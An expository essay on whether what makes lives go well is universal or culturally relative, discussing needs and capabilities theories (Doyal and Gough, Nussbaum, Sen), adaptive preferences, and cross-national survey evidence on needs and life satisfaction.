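# Universalism and Cultural Relativism about What Makes Lives Go Well

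## What the disagreement is about

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Universalism about wellbeing is the view that the same things make lives go well for all human beings. Cultural relativism is the view that what makes a life go well depends on the culture the person lives in. Philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists have worked on the question, largely in separate literatures. The question also matters in practice, because a government that sets policy by happiness surveys has to assume something about what would improve its citizens' lives, and so does a company whose AI system advises users in many countries.

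The verb "make" is ambiguous in both definitions. "Friendship makes a life go well" can mean that friendship is part of what a good life is, or that it tends to produce something else, such as contentment, which is what a good life consists in. Someone can be a universalist on one reading and a relativist on the other, and a fair amount of the dispute comes from people answering different questions.

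### What the word covers

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the example of a charitable gift to distinguish wellbeing from moral value. The gift may be morally good and good for its recipients, but whether giving it was good for the donor remains an open question. Wellbeing also differs from happiness in the everyday sense, which is often a passing feeling of contentment.

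Theories of what wellbeing consists in fall into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people regardless of how much they enjoy or want them. Most philosophers look for a single account that fits every individual whose life can go well or badly, and the encyclopedia entry calls them invariabilists. The entry mentions dissenters who propose separate accounts for children and adults, or for humans and other animals, but none who propose separate accounts for different cultures.

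An invariabilist can still think that different things are good for different people. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, and people who grow up in different cultures come to want different things, then different things will be good for them, even though the same account of wellbeing applies everywhere. A desire theorist can therefore be a universalist about the theory and something close to a relativist about the list of goods, so neither label is very informative unless the person using it specifies which level it applies to.

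Even the definition is not entirely neutral. Brown and Potter (2024), in *Integrating the Philosophy and Psychology of Well-Being*, point out that most historical traditions do not clearly separate a person's wellbeing from the wider ethical idea of living well. When someone raised in such a tradition calls a dutiful life good, it may be unclear whether they mean good for the person living it, morally good, or both.

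### Four claims that people run together

A statement about wellbeing and culture can be a claim about any of these:

1. what a good life consists of, that is, its constituents;
2. what causes a life to go well or badly;
3. what people want from their lives;
4. how people report on their lives when someone asks.

Brown and Potter assign the first mainly to philosophy, and most of the empirical work on causes, correlates and indicators to psychology. In *Well-being and culture*, Berkessel and Oishi (2025) similarly distinguish, within psychology, what it means to be happy from what makes people happy. They think both can vary with culture.

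An example that the psychologist Tim Lomas uses for the universalist side shows how easily one claim can be mistaken for another. *Positive cross-cultural psychology* (Lomas, 2015) reports that Diener and Seligman found comparably low life satisfaction among homeless people in Calcutta and in California. These self-reports support a universal claim about causes, provided that both groups use the answer scale in the same way. They leave open whether a satisfied life is the same thing as a good one, and a relativist about constituents would want to argue that point.

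Suppose a woman turns down a better job abroad because it would hurt her parents, whom she lives with. She says that harmony in the family matters more to her than her own satisfaction. She and a friend can agree on what she wants and on the fact that quarrels at home make her miserable, as they would most people. They may still disagree about what her good consists of. The friend thinks peace at home is good for her only so far as it keeps her content. The woman thinks it is part of her life's going well, even in months when she feels no contentment. It is also possible that she has given up some of her own wellbeing for her parents' sake, in which case her choice is a question of morality. If she rates her satisfaction with life at six out of ten, that rating is consistent with all of these readings.

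In the interviews behind *Exploring health and well-being in Taiwan*, 96% of participants brought up family when they discussed wellbeing, and they often described their own wellbeing as hardly distinguishable from their family's. It is hard to say whether this means that their family's wellbeing is part of their own or that it is a cause of it. The encyclopedia entry discusses the same problem in Aristotle's view of friendship, and recommends saying that my wellbeing depends on my friend's rather than that my friend's is part of mine. Someone who thinks the self is partly made up of its relationships might not accept this advice.

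### The main survey measures

Psychologists use "subjective wellbeing" to mean people's own evaluations of their lives together with their positive and negative feelings. To measure life satisfaction, interviewers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall. On the Cantril ladder, people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). To measure affect, interviewers ask about feelings such as joy or anger, usually over a recent period.

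Brown and Potter describe two further approaches, which psychologists call eudaimonic, after the Greek word usually translated as "happiness". Carol Ryff's measure of psychological wellbeing covers self-acceptance, positive relations with others, autonomy, mastery of one's environment, purpose in life and personal growth. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci focus instead on meeting three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties to others).

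Other researchers ask about interdependent happiness, meaning happiness understood as harmony with others and shared wellbeing, or change whose life the question is about. *Happiness Meanders*, a dataset of answers from 48 countries between 2017 and 2019, separates whose wellbeing people judge (their own or their family's) from how they judge it. It starts from the complaint that the standard measures are individualist, which relativists make in more general terms.

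Any of these scores may be a stand-in for wellbeing rather than wellbeing itself. Brown and Potter note that a psychologist may use life satisfaction to stand in for something too hard to measure directly, such as whether a person's desires are fulfilled. Two researchers can therefore use different measures and hold the same view of wellbeing, or use the same measure and disagree about what it stands for.

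### Descriptive and normative relativism

Descriptive relativism about wellbeing is the empirical claim that cultures differ deeply in their views of what a good life is. Normative relativism is the claim that what is good for people varies with those views. Fieldwork and surveys can support the descriptive claim, but the normative claim needs an argument as well.

Moral philosophers make a parallel distinction with different names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines "descriptive" relativism as the claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep and widespread and outweigh the agreements. It defines "metaethical" relativism as the claim that the truth or justification of moral judgements is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. It uses "normative" for a further thesis about how to treat people with whom one disagrees,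 most commonly that one should tolerate them. Most philosophers deny that relativism implies tolerance, and a relativist about wellbeing is not committed to tolerance either.

Another distinction from that literature applies here, between appraiser and agent relativism. Appraiser relativists hold that whether a judgement is correct depends on the standards of the person making it, while agent relativists hold that it depends on the standards of the person it is about. Cultural relativism about wellbeing is naturally a form of agent relativism. On this view, how well life goes for the woman who stayed with her parents depends on the standards of the culture she lives in, whatever a foreign observer thinks of her decision.

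The normative claim does not follow from the descriptive one alone, because people can be wrong about what is good for them, even when everyone around them agrees. If everyone in a town believes that smoking is harmless, some smokers there will still get lung disease. People may also disagree only about causes, or pursue the same end by different means because their circumstances differ. In ethics, the usual argument for metaethical relativism adds a second premise, that it is implausible that reasoning can always resolve fundamental disagreements. An argument about wellbeing needs a similar premise. Agreement among all cultures would not prove their answer right either, since they might all share a mistake.

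Some psychologists have taken cultural variation to imply that there is no universal notion of wellbeing, as Tiberius (2004) notes in *Cultural differences and philosophical accounts of well-being*. She replies by distinguishing a formal analysis of what it is for something to be good for a person from a substantive account of which things are good for people. She argues that the cultural differences discovered so far do not undermine the formal analysis. Cultural differences are relevant to the substantive account, though not always as directly as one might assume.

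How directly evidence of cultural differences bears on the disagreement seems to depend on one's theory of wellbeing. For a desire theorist, evidence that people in two cultures want different things is evidence that different things are good for them. For a hedonist, it matters only insofar as those wants affect how much pleasure and pain people have. An objective list theorist can accept all of the evidence without changing the list, but then needs to explain why so many people fail to recognize the goods on it.

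### From extreme relativism to extreme universalism

In a textbook, the psychologist John Berry and colleagues arrange scholarship in cross-cultural psychology (the comparison of psychology across cultures) on a scale with four positions. Lomas reports the scale and adds some detail.

| Position | What its holders think |
|---|---|
| Extreme relativism | Culture creates all of human experience, which is therefore particular to each culture |
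| Moderate relativism | Culture shapes aspects of experience, perhaps out of universal needs and qualities |
| Moderate universalism | Behaviour shows both similarities and differences across cultures |
| Extreme universalism ("absolutism" in earlier editions) | Human psychology is basically the same everywhere, and culture makes no important difference to it |

Lomas cites Berry and colleagues' remark that few scholars hold either extreme, though he sees an occasional one on both sides. The two moderate positions are hard to tell apart, since someone who thinks that culture shapes shared needs into local forms could accept either. Lomas himself prefers a hybrid label, "universal relativism", for the middle ground between universalism and relativism.

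The debate is worth having even though nearly everybody in it is a moderate, because moderates can still disagree about what makes a life go well. The scale sorts views about psychology and behaviour, so it mostly concerns causes, what people want and what they report. A moderate universalist on this scale could hold either that the woman in the example is better off for having stayed or that she is not. Moderates can also disagree widely about how much culture matters to a life compared with, say, health or income, which the scale does not measure.

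### The independent and the interdependent self

Much of the psychological evidence on the relativist side goes back to a distinction between two ways people understand themselves. *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) introduces the distinction with anecdotes. An American parent whose child won't eat supper is likely to mention starving children elsewhere and tell the child to feel lucky to be different from them. A Japanese parent is likely to mention the farmer who worked hard to grow the rice and will feel bad if nobody eats it.

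People with an independent self see their behaviour as the product of their own thoughts, feelings and abilities, which they regard as largely stable across situations. Other people matter to them mainly as a standard of comparison or source of confirmation. People with an interdependent self see their behaviour as part of a relationship and organise it around what they believe the others in that relationship think, feel and do. They have opinions and talents too, but regard these as tied to particular situations and see the ability to restrain them as a mark of maturity. Markus and Kitayama found the clearest examples of the independent self in America and Western Europe, and of the interdependent self in Japan and elsewhere in Asia. They extended the interdependent pattern to Africa, Latin America and much of southern Europe.

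Markus and Kitayama meant these as general tendencies. They warned that the American pattern may fit White middle-class men of Western European descent best, and that individuals within any culture vary. Later work suggests that the contrast is cruder still. For *Beyond the ‘east–west’ dichotomy* (2016), Vignoles, Owe and colleagues surveyed 2,924 students in 16 nations and then 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Some of Markus and Kitayama's predictions held up, but fitting the data took seven separate dimensions, and cultural groups were independent in some ways and interdependent in others. *Understanding stress from a cultural perspective* points out that both kinds of self-understanding may also coexist in one person.

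The distinction suggests why people asked about "your life" may not all have the same thing in mind. But it only describes how people see themselves. Whether the good of a person who feels inseparable from their family is actually inseparable from the family's good is again a question about what wellbeing consists of.

### Who the samples are

Markus and Kitayama complained that most of what psychologists knew about human nature rested on the independent view of the self. Some twenty years later, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) described a wider problem in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, which was that psychology relied heavily on subjects from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. They cite a count in which 96% of the subjects in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 came from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of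 the world's population. A randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West.

The imbalance has eased only a little, if at all. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) examined 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023. Western countries supplied 67.6% of them, Asia 9.9%, and Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together 8.7%. The articles did not state a country for another 13.1%, and if most of those samples were Western too, the Western share would be about 80%. *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* puts the non-Western share of samples in the American journal *Psychological Science* at 9% in early 2023, compared with 10% in both 2014 and 2017.

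Wellbeing research has better international data than most of psychology, because large surveys have measured happiness across countries for decades. The evidence on what wellbeing consists of is weaker. According to *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, most of the evidence for grouping its components into a hierarchy comes from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) samples. A list of components may therefore look universal because researchers drew it up and tested it among similar people.

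Relativists often cite Henrich and colleagues, whose review supports them less than they might hope. It found that WEIRD people are frequent outliers in matters such as visual perception, fairness and self-concept. It deliberately left out levels of happiness because researchers already expect those to vary between societies. Henrich and colleagues also expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology, but they object that nobody can yet say which parts, because samples are drawn so heavily from one kind of society.

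## The universalist case from human needs and capabilities

Skewed samples make it hard to learn from surveys what all people share. Some universalists have instead asked what anyone must have to live any kind of life. They call these things needs, and going without them harms any human being, whatever that person wants or believes. For example, a sailor who has never heard of vitamin C, and would not ask for it, still gets scurvy without it.

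Few people would dispute that about vitamins. It is much harder to show, without assuming one culture's idea of a good life, that anything beyond bare survival is a need in this sense.

### Harm, health and autonomy

Len Doyal and Ian Gough make a universalist case from human needs in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). Gough's *Lists and thresholds* restates their argument and compares it with a rival theory by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The argument begins with serious harm, which a person suffers when something fundamentally disables her in pursuing her own vision of the good. Anxiety or unhappiness alone does not count. Doyal and Gough also describe serious harm as an obstacle to taking part in society, because people learn what they are capable of by dealing with others, and everyone pursues their aims within some form of social life. A nun and a stockbroker want different things,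 but a stroke that left them unable to speak or plan would seriously harm both.

Doyal and Gough then ask what a person needs to take part in any society. Borrowing from Kant, they answer that she needs a living, working body and a mind that can deliberate and choose. Physical health and autonomy are therefore the two basic needs. By autonomy they mean only the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. A person's autonomy depends on her mental and emotional capacities, how well she understands her culture and what it expects of her, and whether she has opportunities to do things that matter in her society. A devout villager who has never questioned a local custom can have plenty of autonomy by this definition.

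They also recognise a higher level, critical autonomy, which is the ability to compare cultures' rules, reflect on the rules of one's own culture, work with others to change them and, as a last resort, leave. This requires political freedom. Someone who thinks a good life consists in staying true to inherited ways could accept the case for health and modest autonomy but still object to critical autonomy. The argument from participation gives her little reason to change her mind, since people can take part in a society without being able to question it.

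A relativist might object that health is no more universal than cuisine, because people in different places have different ideas of what illness is. Doyal and Gough reply with the examples of tuberculosis and severe depression, which is a harder case. They cite evidence that depressed people in very different cultures suffer from hopelessness, indecision, a sense of futility and lack of energy, and that these symptoms disable them in similar ways however they explain what is wrong. Gough concedes that he and Doyal did not deal systematically with the problems of measuring mental illness across cultures. Still, their reply requires only that the disability be the same, even if the explanations differ.

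### Needs and satisfiers

Doyal and Gough explain how people can all need health and autonomy yet live so differently. They distinguish needs from satisfiers, a distinction they take from the economist Manfred Max-Neef. A satisfier is a local object, activity or relationship through which people meet a need. A herder's felt tent and a brick terraced house are different satisfiers of the same need for shelter. An observer who looked only at the buildings might conclude that herders and townspeople need different things.

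Doyal and Gough wanted something more specific than "health" and less local than "brick house", so they looked for the properties that satisfiers must have everywhere. Any dwelling has to keep out the weather and the pests that carry disease, and any diet has to supply enough calories. They call these properties universal satisfier characteristics, or intermediate needs, and sort them into eleven groups.

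| Basic need | Intermediate needs that mainly serve it |
|---|---|
| Physical health | Adequate nutrition and safe water; housing that gives protection; safe working conditions; surroundings free of physical hazards; safe contraception and childbirth; suitable medical care |
| Autonomy | A secure childhood; significant primary relationships; physical security; economic security; appropriate education |

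Doyal and Gough include something on their list of needs only if it contributes to physical health or autonomy in every culture. They leave out sexual relationships because some people live healthy, autonomous lives without them. To decide what qualifies, they use scientific evidence about causes and anthropologists' knowledge of how different peoples live. They also want to hear from the people whose needs are in question. The list can change as knowledge grows.

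This is the causal claim among the four that people confuse. Lomas describes the eleven items as intrinsically important, but Gough includes them only because they contribute to health and autonomy, which he treats as preconditions for whatever else a person cares about. So a relativist about what a good life consists of could accept nearly the whole theory.

### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum's list is richer, and she states it in terms of capabilities. The economist Amartya Sen uses this word for what a person is able to do or be, rather than what she does or owns. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) illustrates the difference with Gandhi's fasting to protest British rule. Gandhi was as undernourished as a famine victim, but he could have eaten.

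Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten central capabilities:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using them in ways that an adequate education has cultivated.
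5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear blighting one's development.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on one's plans.
7. Affiliation: living with and for others, and having the social bases of self-respect.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
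10. Control over one's environment: political participation, and property and work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and argues that such a life requires all ten capabilities. A society is not fully just, in her view, unless it secures each of them for every citizen up to some threshold. She offers the list for political purposes, as a minimum rather than a complete account of wellbeing, and someone with all ten could still have a miserable life.

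Nussbaum defends her list of capabilities across traditions largely by pointing out how little it prescribes. She keeps the items abstract so that each country can specify them in light of its history. She thinks a free speech law that suits Germany, for example, might be too restrictive for the United States. She also argues that governments should secure each capability and let individuals decide whether to use it. The Amish believe it is wrong to take part in politics, so compulsory voting would violate their convictions, but they support the right to vote. She avoids resting the list on any religious or metaphysical doctrine, hoping that people with different doctrines will find their own reasons to endorse it. She would use the list to persuade other states, and would support coercion only in response to grave crimes against humanity.

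Gough also summarises Nussbaum's replies in *Women and Human Development* (2000) to people who would rather leave other cultures alone. Those who appeal to "the culture" overlook that cultures change, borrow from one another and contain people who disagree. Those who value diversity must decide what to do about practices that hurt people. And anyone who objects to paternalism because people should choose for themselves has already accepted one universal value, the opportunity to think and choose. This last reply works only against relativists who care about individual choice, and other relativists might defend the authority of the community instead.

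The weak point in Nussbaum's argument is the step from dignity to these ten particular items. Claassen and Düwell (2013), in *The Foundations of Capability Theory. Comparing Nussbaum and Gewirth*, argue that the idea of a dignified life cannot provide the justification she needs. Nussbaum claims that the list already reflects some agreement among people from different cultures, but Gough finds little evidence of this, and she admits that there is no consensus on the item about other species. One would also expect ideas of dignity to vary with culture. Doyal and Gough rely on weaker assumptions than Nussbaum, but they also reach more limited conclusions.

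### Sen's objection to a fixed list

Sen has never drawn up such a list. He readily names capabilities that matter, such as being well nourished, moving about, getting an education and taking part in public life, and he thinks some basic ones will appear on every society's list. But he objects to a list that theorists fix in advance and regard as complete.

Which capabilities belong on a list depends partly on its purpose. When Sen helped the economist Mahbub ul Haq create the Human Development Index, they included only a few capabilities that the available statistics could measure. A list made for another purpose might need quite different ones. The choice also depends on circumstances. In India in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and to worry less about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Since the spread of the internet,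 that capability has become important too. People also learn from argument which capabilities matter. Sen credits feminist economists with bringing out the importance of freedom from fixed family roles, which few had clearly recognised before. People who agree on a list still have to weigh its items against each other, and the right weights change with conditions.

Nussbaum thinks this leaves too much open. She points out that freedoms conflict. Landowners' freedom to keep their land limits what land reform can do for the poor, and women cannot be safe at work unless men lose the freedom to harass them. A society therefore has to decide which freedoms are central. If it decides by tradition, women are likely to fare badly, because they have been second-class citizens under many traditional accounts of justice.

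Nussbaum and Sen are closer than their dispute suggests. Nussbaum treats her list of capabilities as open to revision, and Sen calls it extremely useful for setting out minimal rights against deprivation. They disagree about whether a philosopher can justify such a list before the public has debated it. Sen wants that debate to cross borders, so his alternative isn't relativist either. He takes from Adam Smith the idea that people can judge their own customs properly only by viewing them from a certain distance, as outsiders might.

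### Needs in psychology

Psychologists who write about needs mostly want to know what people require to feel and function well, and they can check their theories against questionnaire answers. In Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory, people need competence, the sense of being effective at what they do; relatedness, the sense of being close to people who care about them; and autonomy, the sense that they endorse their own actions. A person who depends heavily on her family and does what they ask can still act autonomously in this sense if she endorses what she is doing, even though the word ordinarily suggests independence from others. For example, a woman who turns down a job abroad for her parents' sake acts autonomously if she believes in her reasons, but not if she stays only because she dreads their reproach.

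Unlike Ryan and Deci, Doyal and Gough use "autonomy" to mean a capacity to choose, which a person may have while spending most of her days on things she would rather not do. Testing whether autonomy in Ryan and Deci's sense benefits people everywhere requires cross-national data.

Euler (2019), in *Psychological Universals in the Study of Happiness*, argues that cultures with different ideals of happiness nevertheless serve the same needs. Euler draws on Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory and on a list by the psychologist Martin Seligman that includes achievement. In one case, a Korean student chose a lucrative career so that he could honour his parents by buying them a Mercedes. Euler holds that reaching a goal for one's parents meets the need for achievement just as well as reaching one for oneself. That may be right, but if achieving anything at all counts, it is hard to see what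 evidence could count against the claim. A better test is Euler's case of a student from Singapore who planned to marry his fiancée because society expected it. On Ryan and Deci's theory, the marriage would be compatible with his need for autonomy if he endorsed the expectation, but would frustrate that need if he was only trying to avoid disapproval, even if it pleased everyone else.

The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven applies the idea of needs to whole societies. In his livability theory, as Lomas summarises it, people's subjective wellbeing depends on how well their environment suits human needs ("liveability") and on their own ability to take advantage of it ("life-ability"). A society's customs would then affect happiness mainly by changing how well the environment suits needs that everyone has. Lomas notes that some earlier theorists, such as Abraham Maslow, thought people attend to higher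 needs once they have met lower ones, but later researchers have questioned this ranking. Supportive relationships, for instance, may partly protect people from the psychological costs of poverty.

If Veenhoven is right, average happiness is a fair guide to how well a society meets its members' needs. Doyal and Gough would be warier, because they do not define harm by how people feel. Their caution is justified if people can become content even when their needs are unmet.

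### Adaptive preferences

An adaptive preference is one a person forms by adjusting to deprivation or restricted options. Sen's main example is women whom society treats as inferior. According to Nussbaum, Sen argues that these women often adjust their desires to their second-class status. A government that judged their wellbeing by their satisfaction might see no reason to change anything. Sen has also remarked that many women absorb the outlook of a male-dominated society so thoroughly that they themselves bring about the abortion of female foetuses.

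What people want, and how satisfied they are, depends partly on what they think is possible for them, and deprivation lowers what they think is possible. A deprived person may therefore be content, but her contentment does not show that her life is going well. A hedonist would reject this conclusion, because hedonists believe a pleasant life is good however the person came to enjoy it. The argument is stronger against those who use satisfaction as evidence of something else.

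Health surveys offer some support, because researchers can compare people's reports with other evidence of illness. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although life expectancy and mortality figures suggest that the poor are less healthy. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. Adaptation is only one possible explanation, since people who have never had their blood pressure taken may not know they have hypertension. Either way, self-reports can miss a serious deprivation.

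There is no diagnostic test for a good life, however, so it is less clear who may call someone else's preference adaptive. The philosopher L. W. Sumner raises this difficulty for all objective standards of wellbeing. If the individual's own authentic view does not settle the matter, he asks, who is to decide, an enlightened elite or philosopher kings? Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, replies that anyone who knows the standards can judge, and that judging a life is different from telling the person so, let alone interfering. This answers the charge of presumption, but it helps less when people disagree about the standards themselves, as people from different cultures may.

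Nussbaum's answer, as Gough presents it, seems more promising. She thinks people's judgements are more reliable when they form them while enjoying equal respect, free from intimidation, able to learn about the world and secure against desperate want. She adds that people who have gained new capabilities do not want to go back. Even women who choose to return to the veil, she says, rarely insist that all women should have to wear it. On this test the person herself decides once she has seen the alternatives, but seeing them changes her. Nussbaum acknowledges that education and equal respect shape desires too, so someone still has to judge that these are better conditions for forming a preference than the ones she grew up in.

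The claim that a preference is adaptive is most convincing when there is independent evidence of deprivation, such as malnutrition, violence or exclusion from school, and when people's preferences change once the deprivation ends. The woman who stayed with her parents turned down a better job. Her upbringing no doubt influenced her, but her friend's upbringing influenced him too, and if influence were enough, every preference would be adaptive. People in rich countries can have adaptive preferences too. An office worker who has given up hope of a free evening, and says he doesn't miss it, may have one.

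### Are the lists Western?

Doyal and Gough reason from Kant, and Nussbaum from Aristotle and Marx, so it is natural to suspect that they have described the life of a Western liberal and presented it as universal. Gough cites Roberto Gargarella's complaint that Nussbaum generalises too readily from the United States and India, which cannot represent the West and the rest of the world.

An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true, but universalists have more specific replies. Nussbaum argues that people in every culture ask themselves what they are able to do, so talk of capabilities does not even appear to favour a Western idea. She also uses the list to criticise Western countries, including the United States for not recognising a right to health care. Nussbaum (2014) says that no nation fully meets its demands. The list therefore does not describe how Western people live, though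 it could still express Western ideals that Western countries fail to live up to.

Sen disputes that the ideals are distinctively Western. He notes that the Jewish philosopher Maimonides fled persecution in Europe in the twelfth century and found an honoured place at Saladin's court in Egypt. When the authorities in Rome burned Giordano Bruno at the stake in 1600, the Mughal emperor Akbar was legislating for religious freedom in India. Nelson Mandela wrote that he learned about democracy as a boy from local meetings where anyone who wanted to speak could. Sen adds that supposedly foreign criticisms often come from a country's own dissidents, and that it would insult imprisoned Iranian dissidents to call them ambassadors of Western values. His examples count against the claim that such ideas are foreign to every tradition outside the West. But they mostly concern tolerance and free speech,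 so they support only part of Nussbaum's list, and an emperor's policy is weak evidence of what his subjects valued.

Doyal and Gough's case for rights avoids some of this difficulty because it starts from duties, which every social group imposes. A group that expects a person to do something assumes she can do it, so it would be inconsistent to impose the duty while denying her the health or understanding she needs to carry it out. The argument is ingenious, but it implies that a society would owe women very little if it expected very little of them.

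Levine argues in *Introducing the Capabilities Approach* that if members of a culture dislike an item on the list of capabilities, it is up to them to propose an alternative. His reason is that the disagreement is about the human good, and it makes no sense to say that bodily integrity is a capability for you but not for us. But relativists do say this, so Levine has restated universalism without defending it.

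### Do needs this general settle anything?

In *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book, Soper (1993) describes a dilemma for any theory of universal human needs. If universalists keep their needs abstract enough, even relativists will accept them, but nobody can base a policy on them. The more detail universalists add, the more they risk mistaking their own culture's view of the good for an objective need. Soper still prefers their project to relativism, which she fears people can use to excuse their indifference to the deprivation of others.

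Doyal and Gough try to escape the dilemma by setting standards. For each intermediate need, they look for the smallest amount that produces the best level of health and autonomy. They judge what level is achievable in practice by the countries that do best, which in the late 1980s were Sweden overall, Costa Rica among middle-income countries and Sri Lanka among poor ones. Soper objected that the rest of the world could not copy Sweden's use of energy. Paul Wetherly objected that a standard which depends on what is achievable is historically, and so culturally, relative. Gough accepts that the standard changes over time but denies that it varies between cultures at any one time. He can say this because a poor country's lower target depends on what it can achieve, whatever its people believe.

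Des Gasper's criticism is harder to answer. He thinks the theory claims both too much and too little. In his view, the aim of avoiding serious harm cannot justify critical autonomy or the best possible health care, and it leaves out sex and religion, which many people would put near the centre of a good life. Gough calls the criticism well taken, but thinks that distinguishing the two levels of autonomy partly answers it.

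The list is specific enough to identify a girl without clean water or schooling as deprived, wherever she lives. It is much less useful for the woman and her parents. Whichever way she decides, she will have her health, an education, people close to her and a job. She cannot use Doyal and Gough's theory to tell which life would be better for her, and Nussbaum would insist only that she be free to choose.

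## What cross-national data show about needs and wellbeing

Doyal and Gough tried to work out what everyone needs by asking what taking part in any society requires. Psychologists and economists have instead mostly asked people in many countries whether they have certain things, such as enough food or a friend to call on, and how their lives are going, and then checked whether the answers are correlated. If they are correlated everywhere, universalists have evidence that does not depend on a philosopher's idea of a good life. This evidence needs careful interpretation, though, because the strength of a correlation depends on several factors besides how badly people need the thing in question.

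### Six needs in 123 countries

Louis Tay and Ed Diener carried out the best-known study of this kind, *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011). They analysed answers to the Gallup World Poll from 60,865 people in 123 countries. Using its yes-or-no questions, they measured six needs loosely based on Maslow's theory: basic needs (such as food and shelter), safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. They then examined how meeting each need related to people's ratings of their lives on the Cantril ladder, their positive feelings and their negative feelings.

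Yes-or-no questions are easy to translate but crude. Someone who couldn't afford food once last year gives the same answer as someone who goes hungry every week.

In all regions of the world, people with more of their needs met tended to report better lives. Diener explained in the University of Illinois' *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world* that basic needs were tied more closely to how people rated their lives, and social support, respect, autonomy and mastery to how much they enjoyed their lives. He thought Maslow was largely right about what people need but wrong about the order. People could have good relationships, for example, before their food and safety were fully secure.

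For basic needs and life evaluation, the correlation was 0.31 across the whole sample (0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Within separate regions it was between 0.15 and 0.27. It may seem odd that the worldwide figure is higher than every regional one, since one might expect it to be some sort of average of them. But the worldwide figure also picks up differences between regions. Where more people lack food and shelter, average life evaluations are lower too, and a comparison within one region leaves this out:

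total covariance = average covariance within regions + covariance between regional averages

Pooling data from regions with different averages can raise the correlation between need fulfillment and life evaluation, even if the relationship within each region stays the same. For example, suppose two regions of equal size each have a correlation of 0.2 and a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of 1 on both measures, but the second region averages one point higher on both. When the regions are pooled, the difference between their averages raises the covariance from 0.2 to 0.45 and the variance of each measure from 1 to 1.25. The pooled correlation is therefore 0.45 / 1.25 = 0.36.

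Within each region, people who have enough to eat rate their lives higher than neighbours who don't, but the correlations are modest. These figures are a better guide to the link between food and life ratings than comparisons between regions, which also differ in their governments, hospitals and much else.

Even the regional figures do not show how much an unmet need harms people. Suppose going hungry lowers a person's life evaluation by one standard deviation of the scores among people who eat equally well, wherever they live. If half the population goes hungry, the correlation between having enough to eat and life evaluation will be about 0.45. If only 3% do, it will be about 0.17, because almost everyone gives the same answer about hunger. In a country where everyone gets enough vitamin C, getting enough would not correlate with anything.

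The correlation between social needs and life evaluation was 0.19 in the Middle East but only 0.04 in South East Asia. Relativists might cite this difference as evidence for their view, but Markus and Kitayama's account of culture would lead one to expect relationships to matter a great deal in Asia. The South East Asian correlation may be low because nearly everyone in the samples had someone to rely on, or because friends affect how people there feel from day to day more than how they rate their lives.

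Together, the six needs accounted for 13% of the variance in life evaluation and 23% of the variance in positive feelings. The associations persisted when Tay and Diener controlled for household income, so the measures of need were not just a proxy for income. Still, most of the variation between individuals comes from other sources, such as temperament, events the survey didn't cover and errors in the answers. The 23% may also overstate the effect of needs on feelings, because people who enjoyed themselves yesterday may be more likely to say that others treat them with respect.

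Tay and Diener also found that people rated their lives higher when others in their society had their needs met, even after accounting for whether their own needs were met. Universalists can count this as another cause of wellbeing that applies everywhere. But it suggests that adding up each person's own needs misses part of what a good society does for its members.

### The six factors of the World Happiness Report

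Researchers who compare whole countries can account for much more of the variation. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries each year by their average score on the Cantril ladder. It explains the differences with six factors: GDP per person, healthy life expectancy, social support, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption. These factors are not used to calculate the ranking, though people often assume they are.

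For the latest edition, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, fitted this model to 2,365 yearly averages from 155 countries. The six factors, with an adjustment for survey year, accounted for about 76% of the variation. The model predicts that a country's average score will be about 0.28 points higher if the share of people with someone to count on in trouble is 10 percentage points higher. An equal increase in the share satisfied with their freedom is associated with a score about 0.15 points higher, and a doubling of GDP per person with one about 0.21 points higher. Generosity made no statistically reliable difference.

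A national average over roughly 1,000 people evens out most differences in temperament and luck, leaving less variation to explain. The jump from 13% to 76% therefore does not mean that these factors are far better chosen than Tay and Diener's needs. An influence on individuals can also disappear in national averages. In the same survey, unemployed people are less happy, by about as much as in other research, but Helliwell and colleagues have never found a significant effect of unemployment on national averages.

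The model accounts for less of the variation in feelings, at 43% for positive emotions and 35% for negative ones. Social support, freedom and generosity help predict positive emotions, but GDP and healthy life expectancy do not. Tay and Diener found a similar division among individuals, with material needs linked mainly to ladder scores and social needs mainly to feelings. Whether money or friendship matters more for wellbeing therefore depends on which outcome is measured.

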